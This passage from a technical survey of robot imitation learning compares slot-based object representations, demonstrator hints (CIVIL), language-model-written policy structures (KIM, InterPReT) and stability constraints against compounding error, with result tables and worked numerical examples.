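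For example, suppose a patch on a red cup has the features (2, 0) and a patch on a blue bowl has (0, 2). Slot A starts at (0.6, 0.4) and slot B at (0.4, 0.6). Without the scaling and the learned parts, the cup scores 1.2 with A and 0.8 with B, so A gets 60% of the cup and, by symmetry, 40% of the bowl. The weighted average moves A to (1.2, 0.8). A's share of the cup rises to 69% in the second round and 82% in the third, so A becomes the cup's slot because of a small random difference in starting values.

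Locatello and colleagues and *When Slots Compete* (2026) both note that the procedure resembles soft k-means, a standard clustering method. It includes no definition of an object. During training, a second network rebuilds the image from the slots, which is easier when each slot's small vector describes one coherent region. DINOSAUR, the version used in most of the robot experiments, rebuilds the features of a pretrained vision network instead of the pixels. Training requires no object labels, but the resulting groups may not match the things a robot needs to handle.

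### One group's experiments

The main evidence comes from two papers with the same four authors, from a group at École Centrale de Lyon. *Object-Centric Representations Improve Policy Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (Chapin, Dellandrea and colleagues, 2025) presented a comparison in May 2025, and *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (Chapin, Machado and colleagues, 2026) followed in January 2026. Six of the second paper's seven rows of MetaWorld results under changed conditions also appear in the first. The second paper is in effect a revision with new experiments, so the MetaWorld results count as evidence only once. The papers report tests on different real robot arms.

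MetaWorld is a set of simulated tabletop tasks. The group used ten of them, with 50 demonstrations each, and kept the vision networks frozen while training the policies. These are the success rates in percent:

| Vision network | Features | Familiar | New distractors | New textures | New lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Dense | 76 | 4 | 0 | 22 |
| DINOv2 | Global | 71 | 11 | 3 | 39 |
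| DINOv2 | Dense | – | 39 | 27 | 52 |
| Theia | Dense | 75 | 65 | 28 | 48 |
| DINOv2 + DINOSAUR, trained on photographs | Slots | 73 | 21 | 48 | 71 |
| DINOv2 + DINOSAUR, trained on robot video | Slots | 76 | 46 | 36 | 65 |

The representations scored similarly under familiar conditions but very differently when conditions changed. Slots did best with new textures and lighting, while Theia, which combines what several other vision networks have learned, did best with distractors. The group suggests that Theia handled distractors well because one of those networks, CLIP, learned to match images with text, which may help the policy ignore irrelevant patches.

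The two papers disagree about the most important baseline, DINOv2. The 2025 paper reports only its global features, stating that they always outperformed the dense ones, while the 2026 paper reports the dense features, stating that they were consistently better. Averaged over the three changes, slots trained on photographs lead the global features by 29 percentage points but the dense ones by only 7.

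Both papers also used LIBERO's 90-task suite, but only in familiar conditions. Policies using slots trained on robot video succeeded 77% of the time, about the same as with Theia. With VIDEOSAUR, a version that carries slots from one video frame to the next, success reached 86%. These results are weak evidence of robustness, because other policies with high LIBERO scores did badly in LIBERO-PRO once the objects moved.

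The real-robot tests used an inexpensive SO-100 arm in 2025 and a Franka arm in 2026. Each score comes from about 50 trials spread over four or five tasks:

| Arm | Vision network | Familiar | New distractors | New textures | New lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SO-100 | ResNet-50 | 50 | 8 | 22 | 32 |
| SO-100 | DINOv2, global | 22 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| SO-100 | Theia | 32 | 32 | 28 | 22 |
| SO-100 | DINOSAUR, photographs | 40 | 18 | 32 | 30 |
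| SO-100 | DINOSAUR, robot video | 44 | 28 | 34 | 36 |
| SO-100 | VIDEOSAUR, robot video | 72 | 24 | 50 | 58 |
| Franka | ResNet-50 | – | 15 | 10 | – |
| Franka | DINOv2, dense | – | 6 | 8 | – |
| Franka | Theia | – | 6 | 8 | – |
| Franka | DINOSAUR, photographs | 48 | 27 | 29 | – |
| Franka | DINOSAUR, robot video | 56 | 37 | 44 | – |

On the Franka arm, ResNet-50 roughly matched the best slot model in familiar conditions but fell far behind when the scene changed. The slot models' success rates also dropped a lot, so the constraint only partly solved the problem.

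An earlier study from the same laboratory, Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen (2025), in *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?*, compared a slot model called SAVi with the global features of two other networks, DINO and R3M. It used three simulated tasks with 2,000 demonstrations each and varied the objects, colours and backgrounds even during training. DINO failed at everything. These are the success rates of the other two:

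| Change | Push a cube, R3M | Push a cube, slots | Pick up a cube, R3M | Pick up a cube, slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 69 | 0 | 56 |
| New distractor colours | 26 | 55 | 0 | 44 |
| New background colours | 70 | 60 | 0 | 48 |
| New distractor sizes | 76 | 56 | 0 | 51 |

R3M pushed the cube more successfully than the slot model in every condition except new distractor colours, where R3M lost 62 points and the slot model lost 14. In the second task, R3M usually grasped the cube but released it in the wrong place. Neither model could put a cube into a bin. The slot model had learned from images of these tasks, while R3M and DINO had learned from other data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of slots from that of familiar images.

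### Object structure and pretraining on robot video

The DINOv2 results separate the two effects better. Comparing dense DINOv2 with DINOSAUR trained on photographs keeps the underlying vision network fixed and adds slots. Comparing the two versions of DINOSAUR keeps the slots fixed and changes the training images. The differences in percentage points are:

| What changed | MetaWorld distractors | MetaWorld textures | MetaWorld lighting | Franka distractors | Franka textures |
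|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense features replaced by slots | −18 | +21 | +19 | +21 | +21 |
| Photographs replaced by robot video | +25 | −12 | −6 | +10 | +15 |

Slots helped with textures in both settings and with lighting in the one setting that tested it. They hurt with distractors in MetaWorld but helped with them on the Franka arm. Over the 96 Franka trials per model, the advantage of slots is too large to attribute to chance. The advantage of robot video is a little under two standard errors, so it is less certain.

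On the real arms, robot video helped only when several datasets were combined. With the Franka, training DINOSAUR on any one of three robot datasets gave an overall success rate between 26% and 45%, below the 48% from ordinary photographs. Training on all three gave 56%. VIDEOSAUR showed the same pattern on the SO-100, where internet video gave 58%, single robot datasets 28% to 54%, and the mixture 70%. For real arms, diversity may therefore matter more than whether the images show robots. In simulation, single datasets could help too. On MetaWorld, VIDEOSAUR succeeded 63% of the time with internet video, 71% to 79% with single robot datasets and 76% with the mixture. The group did not train a dense network on the same mixture, so it's unclear whether robot video helps slots in particular.

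Carrying slots over between frames had a larger effect than either change on the SO-100. With the same robot video, VIDEOSAUR succeeded 72% of the time in familiar conditions and DINOSAUR 44%. VIDEOSAUR also rebuilds the features differently, so carrying slots over may not explain the whole gap.

Li, Chapin and colleagues (2026), in *More Structure, Not More Capacity*, held more of the system fixed. Researchers at TU Darmstadt and the Lyon laboratory trained the same policy on 1,000 simulated demonstrations of picking up a cube and placing it at a target. They used the same frozen DINO network for all the representations:

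| Representation | Vectors from two cameras | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 2 | 32.6% |
| 4×4 grid of patches | 32 | 31.7% |
| Slots | 14 | 55.0% |
| Full 14×14 grid | 392 | 1.0% |

The full grid used so much memory that its policy could receive only one moment and predict only one action, so its score is not a fair measure of dense features. The small grid is a weak substitute because it may lose detail about a small cube. The test positions were new, but they came from the same range as the training positions. The experiment therefore supports slots as a good way to learn this task from a fixed number of demonstrations, but provides little evidence about how well they work when conditions change.

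A more direct test of the object assumption would compress the same features into 14 vectors by ordinary attention, without competition between the vectors. The Lyon and Darmstadt comparisons don't include a generic bottleneck of this kind, although a similar one did surprisingly well against copying in Wen and colleagues' experiments. The comparisons also have no baseline that learns from recoloured and relit images, an easier way to prepare a policy for two of the three changes.

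### When slots group the wrong things

Slots did worst with distractors because a new object's features can leak into a slot that the policy relies on. In one difficult MetaWorld scene, the hammer's slot also captured a brown box, so the policy received a vector that described neither object correctly.

More slots can prevent this, and the method allows the number to change after training. Chapin and colleagues kept a slot model frozen and trained a new policy for each number of slots. With four slots, the policy succeeded only 34% of the time in scenes with distractors. With ten, it succeeded 46% of the time with distractors and 76% of the time in familiar scenes. With 20, it succeeded about 60% of the time in both. The extra slots gave distractors separate vectors, but in simple scenes they split objects into parts, which made the task harder for the policy. Testing only in familiar scenes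 would favor ten slots over the more robust 20, so choosing well requires knowing how cluttered the robot's workplace will be.

Slots can also miss small objects. When the robot had to put a small puck on a shelf, slots trained on photographs succeeded 20% of the time and Theia 55%. The 2025 paper suggests that the puck was too small for the model to separate. On an assembly task with a larger object, slots succeeded 90% of the time and Theia 36%.

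Objects can also disappear from view. In a harder task, Li, Chapin and colleagues had the robot stack one cube on another, and it succeeded only 5.3% of the time. In 144 of 200 attempts, it never grasped the cube. As the arm approached the cube, it blocked the view from one of the cameras. The model computed its slots separately for each image, so it had no memory of where the cube had been.

Cloth fits the assumption of separate objects less well. One slot may cover a whole bag, but the robot needs the position of the corner and how the fabric lies. Folding a bag was the only deformable-object task on the real arms. In ten trials per model, the slot models succeeded two to five times and ResNet-50 four times, so there is no sign of an advantage for slots. None of the comparisons tested liquids, where the number of objects can change during the task, as when milk mixes with coffee.

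The assumption is also risky when the robot needs information from the background, for example to wipe a stain off a table. Slot attention keeps the background but can compress it heavily. In one of Li, Chapin and colleagues' images, one slot covered 122 of the 196 patches, mostly table. A small stain could easily be lost from a vector that describes the whole table, though none of these experiments tested that.

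### Telling the model which objects matter

Unless a person marks the relevant features, the policy has to learn which slots to use. *TransMASK* (Parekh, Culbertson and Losey) notes that methods based on object tokens attend to all objects equally. It multiplies the whole input s by a learned matrix M and gives the policy z = Ms. Training should shrink the columns of M for inputs that don't help predict the action. The paper reports about 9% higher success under changed conditions than the next best method. But in the kitchen demonstrations the cup and bowl positions are always equal, so their columns receive the same training signal and the method can't tell which object matters.

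The instruction can indicate which objects the slots should represent. *STORM* (Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen, 2026) extracts the nouns from an instruction, adds "robot arm", and starts one slot from each of these names instead of from a random vector. The paper reports better control than with earlier object-centric models, and better robustness to distractors and to changes in texture and lighting. An obstacle that the instruction doesn't mention has no slot started from its name.

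### Explicit positions and masks

A separate perception system can instead give the policy an object's position, or a mask that marks its pixels. Li, Chapin and colleagues tested explicit positions by taking the target's true location from the simulator and converting it to image coordinates. This raised the success rate of their slot policy from 31% to 55%, a gain about as large as the one from replacing global features with slots. Correcting small errors in the camera calibration added only 3.7 points, so the position didn't have to be exact. A real robot would need another program to find the target.

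The Lyon group also tried masks from Segment Anything (SAM), a network that outlines objects in images, and the policy failed to learn. This is weak evidence against masks in general, because the group had removed the objects' coordinates to make the comparison fair. The policy therefore received information about the objects' appearance but not their positions. The masks were also unstable from one frame to the next and slow to compute.

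Masks worked much better when they also determined the coordinates. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Hierarchical Skill Learning via Object-Centric Representation*, used a vision-language model to choose a skill and an object, such as "press" and "red button". A segmentation network masks the object, and depth cameras turn the mask into a set of 3D points P. The system picks a point t on the object and subtracts it from both the points and the demonstrated path τ:

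P_c = P − t and τ_c = τ − t

An equivariant diffusion policy learns to predict τ_c from P_c and the skill's name. When the robot runs, the system adds t back to the predicted path, and a motion planner moves the hand from one object to the next. The policy's input excludes the table and the other objects, so it can't learn to use them as shortcuts.

With three demonstrations per task, the system succeeded in 82.3% of trials on 22 unfamiliar simulated tasks. The best competing system, 3D-LOTUS++, succeeded in 66.8% with 100 demonstrations per task. The two systems differed in many ways, but Zhao, Qi and colleagues also tested their own with parts removed. Without subtracting t, its average success on five tasks fell from 83% to 12%, which is strong evidence that the object-centred coordinates help.

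The perception system was the weak point. It often masked a whole cabinet instead of one drawer, and two of the unfamiliar drawer tasks never succeeded. On a real robot arm, masks supplied by hand raised success by 20% on making tea and 30% on taking a hammer from a drawer.

Even perfect masks would leave out information that some tasks require. The policy receives only one object at a time. It can't push a block to a marked area of the table, for example, because the block's mask doesn't include that area.

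## Letting the demonstrator state what matters

In the systems described so far, an engineer or a perception program decided what the policy should ignore. The demonstrator usually knows which objects matter, but a recording of the movement doesn't capture this knowledge. Two systems from 2025 get it from people. In CIVIL, the source of the cup-and-bowl example, the demonstrator marks and names the relevant objects. The Knowledge Informed Model (KIM) turns written advice into the policy's formulas.

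### Markers and spoken hints

Before demonstrating a task with CIVIL, the teacher sticks small printed markers on the objects that matter, such as the coffee machine. A camera can determine each marker's position and orientation from its pattern. While steering the arm, the teacher also describes the task aloud, for example by saying "pick up the cup". Software transcribes the speech and draws boxes around the named and marked objects in the recorded images. Afterwards the teacher removes the markers, and the software paints them out of the images.

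Dai and colleagues train the system in two phases. In the first, they black out everything outside the boxes. An encoder f turns each blacked-out image y′ into a short list of features, which the policy uses together with the arm's state x. Training pushes some features to match the markers' positions. The others can hold anything else that helps predict the teacher's actions, such as whether a light is on.

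The robot has no markers or boxes when it works alone. In the second phase, Dai and colleagues therefore freeze f and the policy and train a new encoder c to produce the same features from the original image y. It minimises

Σ ‖f(x, y′) − c(x, y)‖²

In use, c replaces f, and the robot needs only its cameras and joint readings.

In the second phase, c can learn a shortcut. If a bowl stands next to the cup in every recording, c can compute the cup's position from the bowl and still match f perfectly. Extra scenes can prevent this. Where feasible, Dai and colleagues record rearranged objects with markers and prompts but without demonstrating the task, and they use this "play data" only to train c. They describe it as optional, but it may be essential when every demonstration contains such a shortcut.

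### How much the hints helped

In simulation, Dai and colleagues compared CIVIL with ordinary behaviour cloning and four methods that obtain image features in other ways. One task was to pick up a red block, which lay on the left or right of the table in the demonstrations but never in the middle. With 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always picked up the block when it was in the middle, while every baseline succeeded less than 20% of the time. When the block was on the left or right, CIVIL succeeded more than 80% of the time and the baselines more than 50%.

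Besides the hints, CIVIL had the advantage of as many play scenes as demonstrations, with objects in random positions and the block's true position as a label. The only baseline that used these scenes received just the images. CIVIL also beat every baseline on a stacking task with play scenes. In a third task, the robot had to open a drawer or slide a door depending on a light bulb. This task had no play scenes, and its relevant objects stayed in place. CIVIL did significantly better than four other methods, but Dai and colleagues report no significant lead over behaviour cloning, which did surprisingly well.

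In tests on a real arm, the researchers deliberately broke the shortcuts. In one task, the robot had to stir vegetables or scoop meat, and during training a tomato can always sat with the vegetables and a sauce bottle with the meat. In another, a yellow cup always stood behind the button the robot had to press. After 10 or 20 demonstrations per task, the researchers rearranged these objects. CIVIL succeeded significantly more often than both baselines on all four tasks.

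One of those baselines, Task-VIOLA, received separate images of the relevant objects but succeeded less than 15% of the time. It also received features of the whole scene, so it could still use the shortcuts. Its object detection often failed when the gripper touched something, which may explain part of the gap.

Ten people then taught the robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. In five minutes, they gave about 11 demonstrations without hints or about nine with them, so the hints took about as long as two demonstrations. Dai and colleagues pooled the recordings and trained each method on about seven minutes of data. Over 27 trials each, CIVIL succeeded more than 77% of the time and behaviour cloning about 40%. That gap is about three standard errors, but each method was trained on only one pooled data set, so the trials show little about how results vary between teachers. Eight of the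 ten teachers had also interacted with robots before.

Much of the gain came from grasping the cup, which always started in the same place. CIVIL failed to pick it up in 15% of trials, and behaviour cloning failed in 48%. The hints may therefore have made the robot more precise or less sensitive to clutter, as well as better at finding a machine that had moved.

In the kitchen example, one demonstration with the bowl in a different place supplied the same information as the constraint. The study would therefore have had a stronger baseline if the teachers without hints had been asked to spend their five minutes varying the scene.

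### From a sentence to a formula

KIM uses advice about how to act as well as what to look at. In *Sample-Efficient Behavior Cloning Using General Domain Knowledge*, Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2025) tested it on two simulated tasks, including landing a small spacecraft on a pad. The policy receives the craft's position, speed, tilt and rotation, and whether each leg touches the ground. At each step it fires the left, right or main engine, or does nothing.

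The expert was a hand-written program that lands successfully about 89% of the time. The researchers described its strategy in a few paragraphs of English and gave them to the language model GPT-4o. The model listed the quantities the advice mentions, put them in order of calculation, and noted whether each should rise or fall with the others. It then wrote the policy as code:

| Advice, in short | Formula | Starting weights |
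|---|---|---|
| Lean towards the pad, but not too far | target tilt = w1·x + w2·vx + b1, limited to ±0.5 | 0.1, 0.1, 0 |
| Correct the tilt, allowing for rotation | turn = w3·tilt + w4·target tilt + w5·rotation + b2 | −0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0 |
| Stay higher when far from the pad | target height = distance of x from 0 | none |
| In the air, use the main engine to control height | lift = w6·y + w7·target height + w8·vy + b3 | −0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0 |
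| On the ground, use it to stop vertical movement | brake = w9·vy | −0.1 |
| Sometimes do nothing | constant w10 | 0.1 |

Here x and y are the horizontal and vertical positions, and vx and vy are the corresponding speeds. In the air, the left engine's score is "turn" and the right engine's is its negative. A higher score makes an action more likely. The policy has 15 parameters, including the two limits on the tilt.

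Suppose the craft is at x = 0.4, to the right of the pad, and drifting further right at 0.2. With the starting weights, the target tilt is 0.1·0.4 + 0.1·0.2 = 0.06 radians to the left, or about 3 degrees. The direction is right, but the tilt is probably too small. Training then adjusts the weights by gradient descent to make the expert's demonstrated actions more likely. If w1 rose to 0.5 and w2 to 1 (made-up values), the target would be 0.4 radians, or 23 degrees. At a drift of 0.6 it would be 0.8, but the limit would hold it at 0.5. Training tries a grid of values for the limits.

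The formulas exclude many policies that could fit a few landings. For example, x can affect the main engine only through the distance from the pad. If b1 and b2 are zero and the tilt limits are symmetric, mirroring the situation also swaps the left and right engines. The advice therefore produces nearly the same kind of equivariance that other researchers built into their networks.

### A few landings and a noisy racing car

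With the same demonstrations, KIM had a success rate at least 20% higher than an ordinary network with a similar number of parameters, and at least 7% higher than one with 25 times as many. Zhu, Oh and Simmons report that KIM learned to solve the tasks with as few as five demonstrations. The smaller ordinary network did worse than the larger one, so reducing the number of parameters without using the advice did not help.

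The second task was to drive a car around a new track as quickly as possible. A researcher recorded the demonstrations and wrote the advice. KIM performed well with two demonstrations, and with more it still beat a network with 200 times as many parameters. These are the results with ten demonstrations:

| Policy | Successful landings | Racing reward |
|---|---|---|
| KIM | 89.1% | 921.6 |
| – code written by a person from the same advice | 88.0% | 922.0 |
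| – random starting weights | 70.2% | 824.4 |
| Expert | 89.0% | 913.5 |

The language model saved programming work, but a person who followed the same advice wrote an equally good policy. The starting weights mattered more, because they encode the advice about whether one quantity should rise or fall with another.

The researchers also added random noise to the racing policies' actions, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on a steering scale from −1 to 1. KIM kept about 65% of its reward, while the ordinary network's reward fell much more sharply. KIM's advice was to stay near the middle of the track, whereas the ordinary network cut corners, so a small disturbance could more easily push its car off the road.

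The ordinary networks used the training software's default settings, which include no weight decay, so these experiments don't show how KIM compares with a well-regularised network. Both tasks also supply their inputs as a short list of named quantities. A robot with a camera would first need another program to measure them.

### Short advice from ordinary users

The KIM paper acknowledges that the method relies on good instructions and that experts find it hard to give complete ones in a single attempt. A follow-up, *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026), lets people add instructions and demonstrations over several rounds. The researchers recruited 39 people to teach the racing car. Four did not finish, and the researchers excluded one whose results were far below the rest. Of the remaining 34 people, 29 had little or no experience of developing AI. Half gave instructions and demonstrations,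 and the other half gave an ordinary network demonstrations only. The instructions were about 90% shorter than KIM's and included remarks such as "Stay within the grey track". The language model filled in the missing details.

On the familiar track, the two groups' policies had similar average speeds, 51.5 with instructions and 49.6 without. InterPReT's policies were faster by 8.1 on new tracks, by 8.5 from awkward starting positions and by 11.0 with noisy actions. These differences were statistically significant, though not by a wide margin. So incomplete advice can still help when a language model supplies the rest.

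The instructions reduced the amount of driving and produced more robust policies, but there is no evidence that they saved time overall. People who gave instructions recorded 5,455 time steps of driving on average, compared with 9,699 for the other group, a saving of less than three minutes. However, their sessions lasted 35.9 minutes instead of 28.5. The difference in session length was not significant, but the 95% interval runs from about two minutes shorter to 17 minutes longer.

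InterPReT also tested whether the users' advice was necessary. A structure that the language model wrote without any instructions did worse in every condition. So did an ordinary network that received features based on the users' instructions. The first result matters for attempts to replace the human adviser. For example, *AutoFocus-IL* (2025) uses a vision-language model to highlight the relevant parts of existing recordings without extra human work. Such a model may correctly identify a cup as relevant, but it can't detect a particular user's unusual preference unless something in its input reveals it.

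### Missing and wrong advice

In CIVIL, if the teacher mentions an irrelevant object, such as the bowl, it stays visible and the policy can use it as a shortcut, much as in ordinary behaviour cloning. If the teacher forgets a relevant object, the first phase blacks it out. In the stacking task, a light bulb determines whether the red block goes on a blue or a pink one. If the bulb were blacked out, the policy would see similar images paired with different actions, and its training error would reveal the problem. But if the teacher forgot a warning light that stayed off in every demonstration, the training error would not reveal the omission. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that teachers can make both mistakes, but they do not test the effect of either.

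KIM's formulas can also make a mistake visible. The racing advice said to steer less at high speed, which became

steering = w·(target heading − heading)·(1 − speed)

At the maximum speed of 1, the steering is zero for every value of w, so the policy could not fit a recording in which the demonstrator steered at that speed. In KIM's experiments, however, the advice described the strategy behind the demonstrations, so large conflicts between the two were unlikely.

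*Iterative Policy Structure Refinement through Semantic Rollout Analysis* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) examined such conflicts directly. It used a language model to write the racing policy from a task description alone, then fitted the policy to one human demonstration. The policy's average reward was 766.5, compared with 636.6 for an ordinary network and 871.0 for the human. The ordinary network's results varied so much between training runs that its lower average could be due to chance.

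The structure could still be useful for racing, as it scored 901.1 after 2,000 practice runs with a reward. Zhu, Xu and colleagues conclude that it was inconsistent with the demonstration rather than inherently wrong. An assumption can therefore suit a task and still make it harder to imitate a particular person.

In one case, the model had assumed that the car should slow down when its wheels slip. It measured slip by the average wheel reading, which it later interpreted as a sign of the car's speed. The fitted weight was +0.17, so higher readings made the car speed up instead. The model redefined slip twice, but the weight stayed positive. It then forced the weight to be negative, and the fitted value was −0.004. The definition of slip had changed again, so the sizes of the weights aren't directly comparable, but the demonstration seems to have given the assumption little support.

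To find such problems, the language model wrote small tests of the policy's behaviour, ran them on records of its driving and revised the formulas. After four practice drives, the average reward rose to 882.0. When the model revised the formulas without results from practice drives, the reward collapsed. Like de Haan and colleagues' search for causes, the successful method depended on letting the policy act and observing its mistakes. The study covered only car racing and opening a door, both in low-dimensional settings.

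## Motion constrained to be stable

KIM's racing car coped well with noisy steering because it stayed near the middle of the track, where small errors did little harm. Control engineers apply this idea more strictly, allowing only policies under which errors shrink by themselves. The constraint relies on knowledge of how the robot responds to commands, and it directly targets compounding error.

### How errors grow with the length of a task

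Suppose a policy makes a new error of 1 mm at every step, and each step also multiplies the distance the robot has already strayed by a fixed factor. The result depends almost entirely on that factor:

| Factor | Off course after 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 mm | 2 mm |
| 1 | 10 mm | 100 mm |
| 1.05 | 13 mm | 2.6 m |

The classical bound on compounding error is based on the number of mistakes rather than on distances. Suppose a task has H steps, the loss at each step is at most 1, and the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert visits. The expected number of mistakes in those situations is εH. A mistake can at worst ruin the whole task, for a loss of H, so the expected extra loss is at most εH². If ε is 0.1%, the bound is 10 for a task of 100 steps and 40 for a task of 200, so doubling the length quadruples the bound.

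Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, credit an early version of this argument to Ross and Bagnell (2010). The argument suits chess moves or words, where a policy can often choose exactly the expert's action. But a robot arm that moves 19.9 mm instead of 20 mm has, strictly speaking, made a mistake, and it makes one at every step. That means ε = 1 and the bound is H², which is more than the largest possible loss on the task. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a learner can bring its average error close to zero in such a problem and still almost never match the expert exactly.

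### Why a stable robot can still go off course

One might hope that small errors stay small if the robot itself is stable, so Simchowitz and colleagues studied exponentially stable systems, in which the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially over time. They assumed the system was stable in this sense both without control and under the expert's control, and that the expert was smooth and deterministic.

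They proved that errors can still grow exponentially. Let ε_n be the error that a good learner achieves on the demonstrated states after n demonstrations. For any method that learns only from demonstrations and returns a smooth policy, some problem of this kind makes the error in use at least a constant times

min{1.05^H · ε_n, 1/(M·L²)}

Here L limits how steeply the policy's action can change with the state, and M limits how quickly that slope can change. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The second term caps the guaranteed growth. This is a worst-case result about specially constructed systems, so it doesn't predict how fast errors grow on a particular robot.

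The difficulty is that the learner doesn't know how the system responds to its actions. The core of the proof is a pair of systems, which look like this with one choice of numbers:

System 1: x′ = 1.4x + 0.6y + u and y′ = −0.6x + 0.2y + v

System 2: x′ = −0.9x + 0.6y + u and y′ = 0.2y + v

The state is (x, y), the action is (u, v), and x′ and y′ are the values of x and y one step later. With no action, both systems settle at zero. In the demonstrations, both experts choose u = −0.6y and v = 0, which keeps x at zero while y shrinks, so the recordings from the two systems are identical.

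Now suppose a small error makes x slightly different from zero. A learner that has copied the experts will choose u = −0.6y + a·x, but the recordings contain no information about a. Each step multiplies x by 1.4 + a in system 1 and by −0.9 + a in system 2:

| Choice of a | Factor in system 1 | Factor in system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.4 (expert 1) | 0 | −2.3 |
| 0.9 (expert 2) | 2.3 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.4 | −0.9 |
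| −0.25 | 1.15 | −1.15 |

Each expert stabilises its own system and destabilises the other. Errors shrink in system 1 only if a is between −2.4 and −0.4, and in system 2 only if it is between −0.1 and 1.9, so no single value stabilises both. Even at the best compromise, a = −0.25, a 1 mm error grows to 27 cm in 40 steps.

The learner could keep both systems stable by doing nothing, but it would no longer be imitating the expert. In system 1, y stabilizes x because a positive x pushes y down, and the lower y then pulls x down. Copying the experts' u = −0.6y cancels y's pull on x. The full proof adds a region where the expert's behaviour is too complicated to copy exactly, which produces the initial error in x.

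As in the kitchen example, one more demonstration would help. Starting it with x away from zero would show both how the system behaves and how the expert reacts. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a general version of this for experts that stabilise the system. If the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path, the error of plain behaviour cloning grows only in proportion to H, not exponentially. Random noise in the expert's actions can provide that spread, so the result is a theoretical argument for deliberately disturbing the demonstrator.

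### Policies that escape the bound

The bound applies to smooth policies that depend only on the current state and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. Other policies can hedge between the two possibilities. Suppose a system multiplies x by either 1.5 or −1.5 before adding the action, and the learner doesn't know which. A policy that alternates between the actions −1.5x and 1.5x brings x to zero within two steps in either case, although x first triples in magnitude if the first action is the wrong one.

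This may be one reason why diffusion policies and action chunks work well. Simchowitz and colleagues tested several methods on a simulated version of their hard problem. Ordinary behaviour cloning drifted further and further away, and the drift got worse during training even as the error on held-out demonstrations fell. A diffusion policy did better, and executing several actions before observing the state again helped further and kept the drift from growing exponentially. The researchers attribute this to the system's own stability during each chunk. In the long run, however, random actions did better than all the learned policies.

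Such tricks don't always work if the system is unstable without control. The system that multiplies x by 1.5 or −1.5 is unstable, but alternating is enough because the system has only one dimension. For unstable systems with many dimensions, Simchowitz and colleagues constructed problems in which the error can double at every step until it reaches a ceiling. No method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid this growth on all of those problems, whatever kind of policy it returns.

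If the learner knew the dynamics, it could consider only policies that stabilise the system. The rest of the methods in this section try to impose this constraint, usually by assuming simple dynamics or learning a model of them.

### Lyapunov functions and contraction

A Lyapunov function V gives every position a height, which is zero at the goal x\* and positive everywhere else. If f(x) is the velocity that the policy chooses at x, the motion must always go downhill:

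∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 for every x other than x\*

Under the usual technical conditions, the hand then ends up at the goal wherever it starts, much as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl.

A motion is contracting if the distance between any two of its paths shrinks at least as fast as e^(−αt) for some positive rate α. In *Diffeomorphic Obstacle Avoidance for Contractive Dynamical Systems via Implicit Representations*, Simmoteit, Schillinger and Rozo (2025) say that such a system quickly "forgets" where it started.

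Both properties are easy to see in one dimension. Suppose the goal is at 10 cm and the policy always moves the hand half of the remaining distance. The Lyapunov function is V = (10 − x)². Someone pushes the hand back by 4 cm when it reaches 5 cm:

| Step | Undisturbed hand | Pushed hand | Gap | V for the pushed hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 cm | 1 cm | 4 cm | 81 |
| 2 | 7.5 cm | 5.5 cm | 2 cm | 20.3 |
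| 3 | 8.75 cm | 7.75 cm | 1 cm | 5.1 |
| 4 | 9.38 cm | 8.88 cm | 0.5 cm | 1.3 |

The gap halves at every step, so this is the first row of the error table. For costs that change gradually, Simchowitz and colleagues bound the extra cost when the policy is in use. If each step multiplies disturbances by ρ, and the policy's action changes by at most L for each unit of change in the state, the extra cost is at most (2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times the policy's total error on the demonstrated states. Here ρ and L are both 0.5, so the multiplier is 5 for a task of any length.

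In more than one dimension, Lyapunov stability and contraction differ. Suppose someone bumps a robot's arm while it is carrying a cup around a vase. A Lyapunov function guarantees only that the cup will reach its destination, and the function can decrease all along a path that goes through the vase. Contraction also requires the disturbed path to converge to the original one. But it prevents nearby paths from separating, so a contracting policy can't copy both routes if the demonstrator sometimes passed the vase on the left and sometimes on the right from almost the same place.

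### From Gaussian mixtures to contracting networks

According to Pérez-Dattari, Leiva and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Dynamics Flow*, Khansari-Zadeh and Billard pioneered stable motion learning with Gaussian mixture models, which cover the demonstrations with a set of overlapping ellipsoids. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Elastic Motion Policy*, give a common form:

velocity = Σ_k γ_k(x)·A_k·(x − x\*)

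Each matrix A_k describes a simple linear motion, and the weight γ_k(x) determines how much that motion counts near x. The Lyapunov function is V(x) = (x − x\*)ᵀP(x − x\*), where P is positive definite. Training fits each A_k to the demonstrations but requires A_kᵀP + PA_k to be negative definite, so each linear motion lowers V from every position. The weights are never negative, so any mixture of the motions lowers V too.

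This V is constant along each ellipse around the goal, and the hand may cross each ellipse only inwards. The model therefore can't reproduce a demonstration that backs away from the goal before approaching it, unless the ellipses can be shaped so that the whole path crosses them inwards. Later methods learn a smooth transformation of the space and measure the distance to the goal after applying it. The curves of constant V can then have much more complicated shapes in the original space.

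Other researchers built contraction into neural networks. Simmoteit and colleagues use a network that learns the velocity's matrix of slopes instead of the velocity itself. The network outputs a matrix J, the slopes are set to −(JᵀJ + ε), with a small positive ε, and adding them up along a line gives the velocity. In one dimension, the slope is −(w² + ε), which is negative for any output w. A hand further to the right therefore always has a lower rightward velocity than one further to the left, so the gap between them closes. Simmoteit and colleagues also describe contractive policies by Abyaneh and colleagues, which build in contraction by combining recurrent equilibrium networks with invertible layers.

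### Stable-BC, noise and denoising

Stable-BC (Mehta et al., 2024) uses a penalty instead of a special architecture. Suppose the next state is x + π(x), where π(x) is the policy's action. Each step then multiplies a small deviation from the demonstrated path by 1 + π′, where π′ is the policy's slope. Stable-BC penalises policies under which deviations would grow. It can therefore require the policy to react to a deviation, for example with a slope of −0.5, whereas a generic penalty on the policy's sensitivity would pull the slope towards zero and leave the deviation uncorrected.

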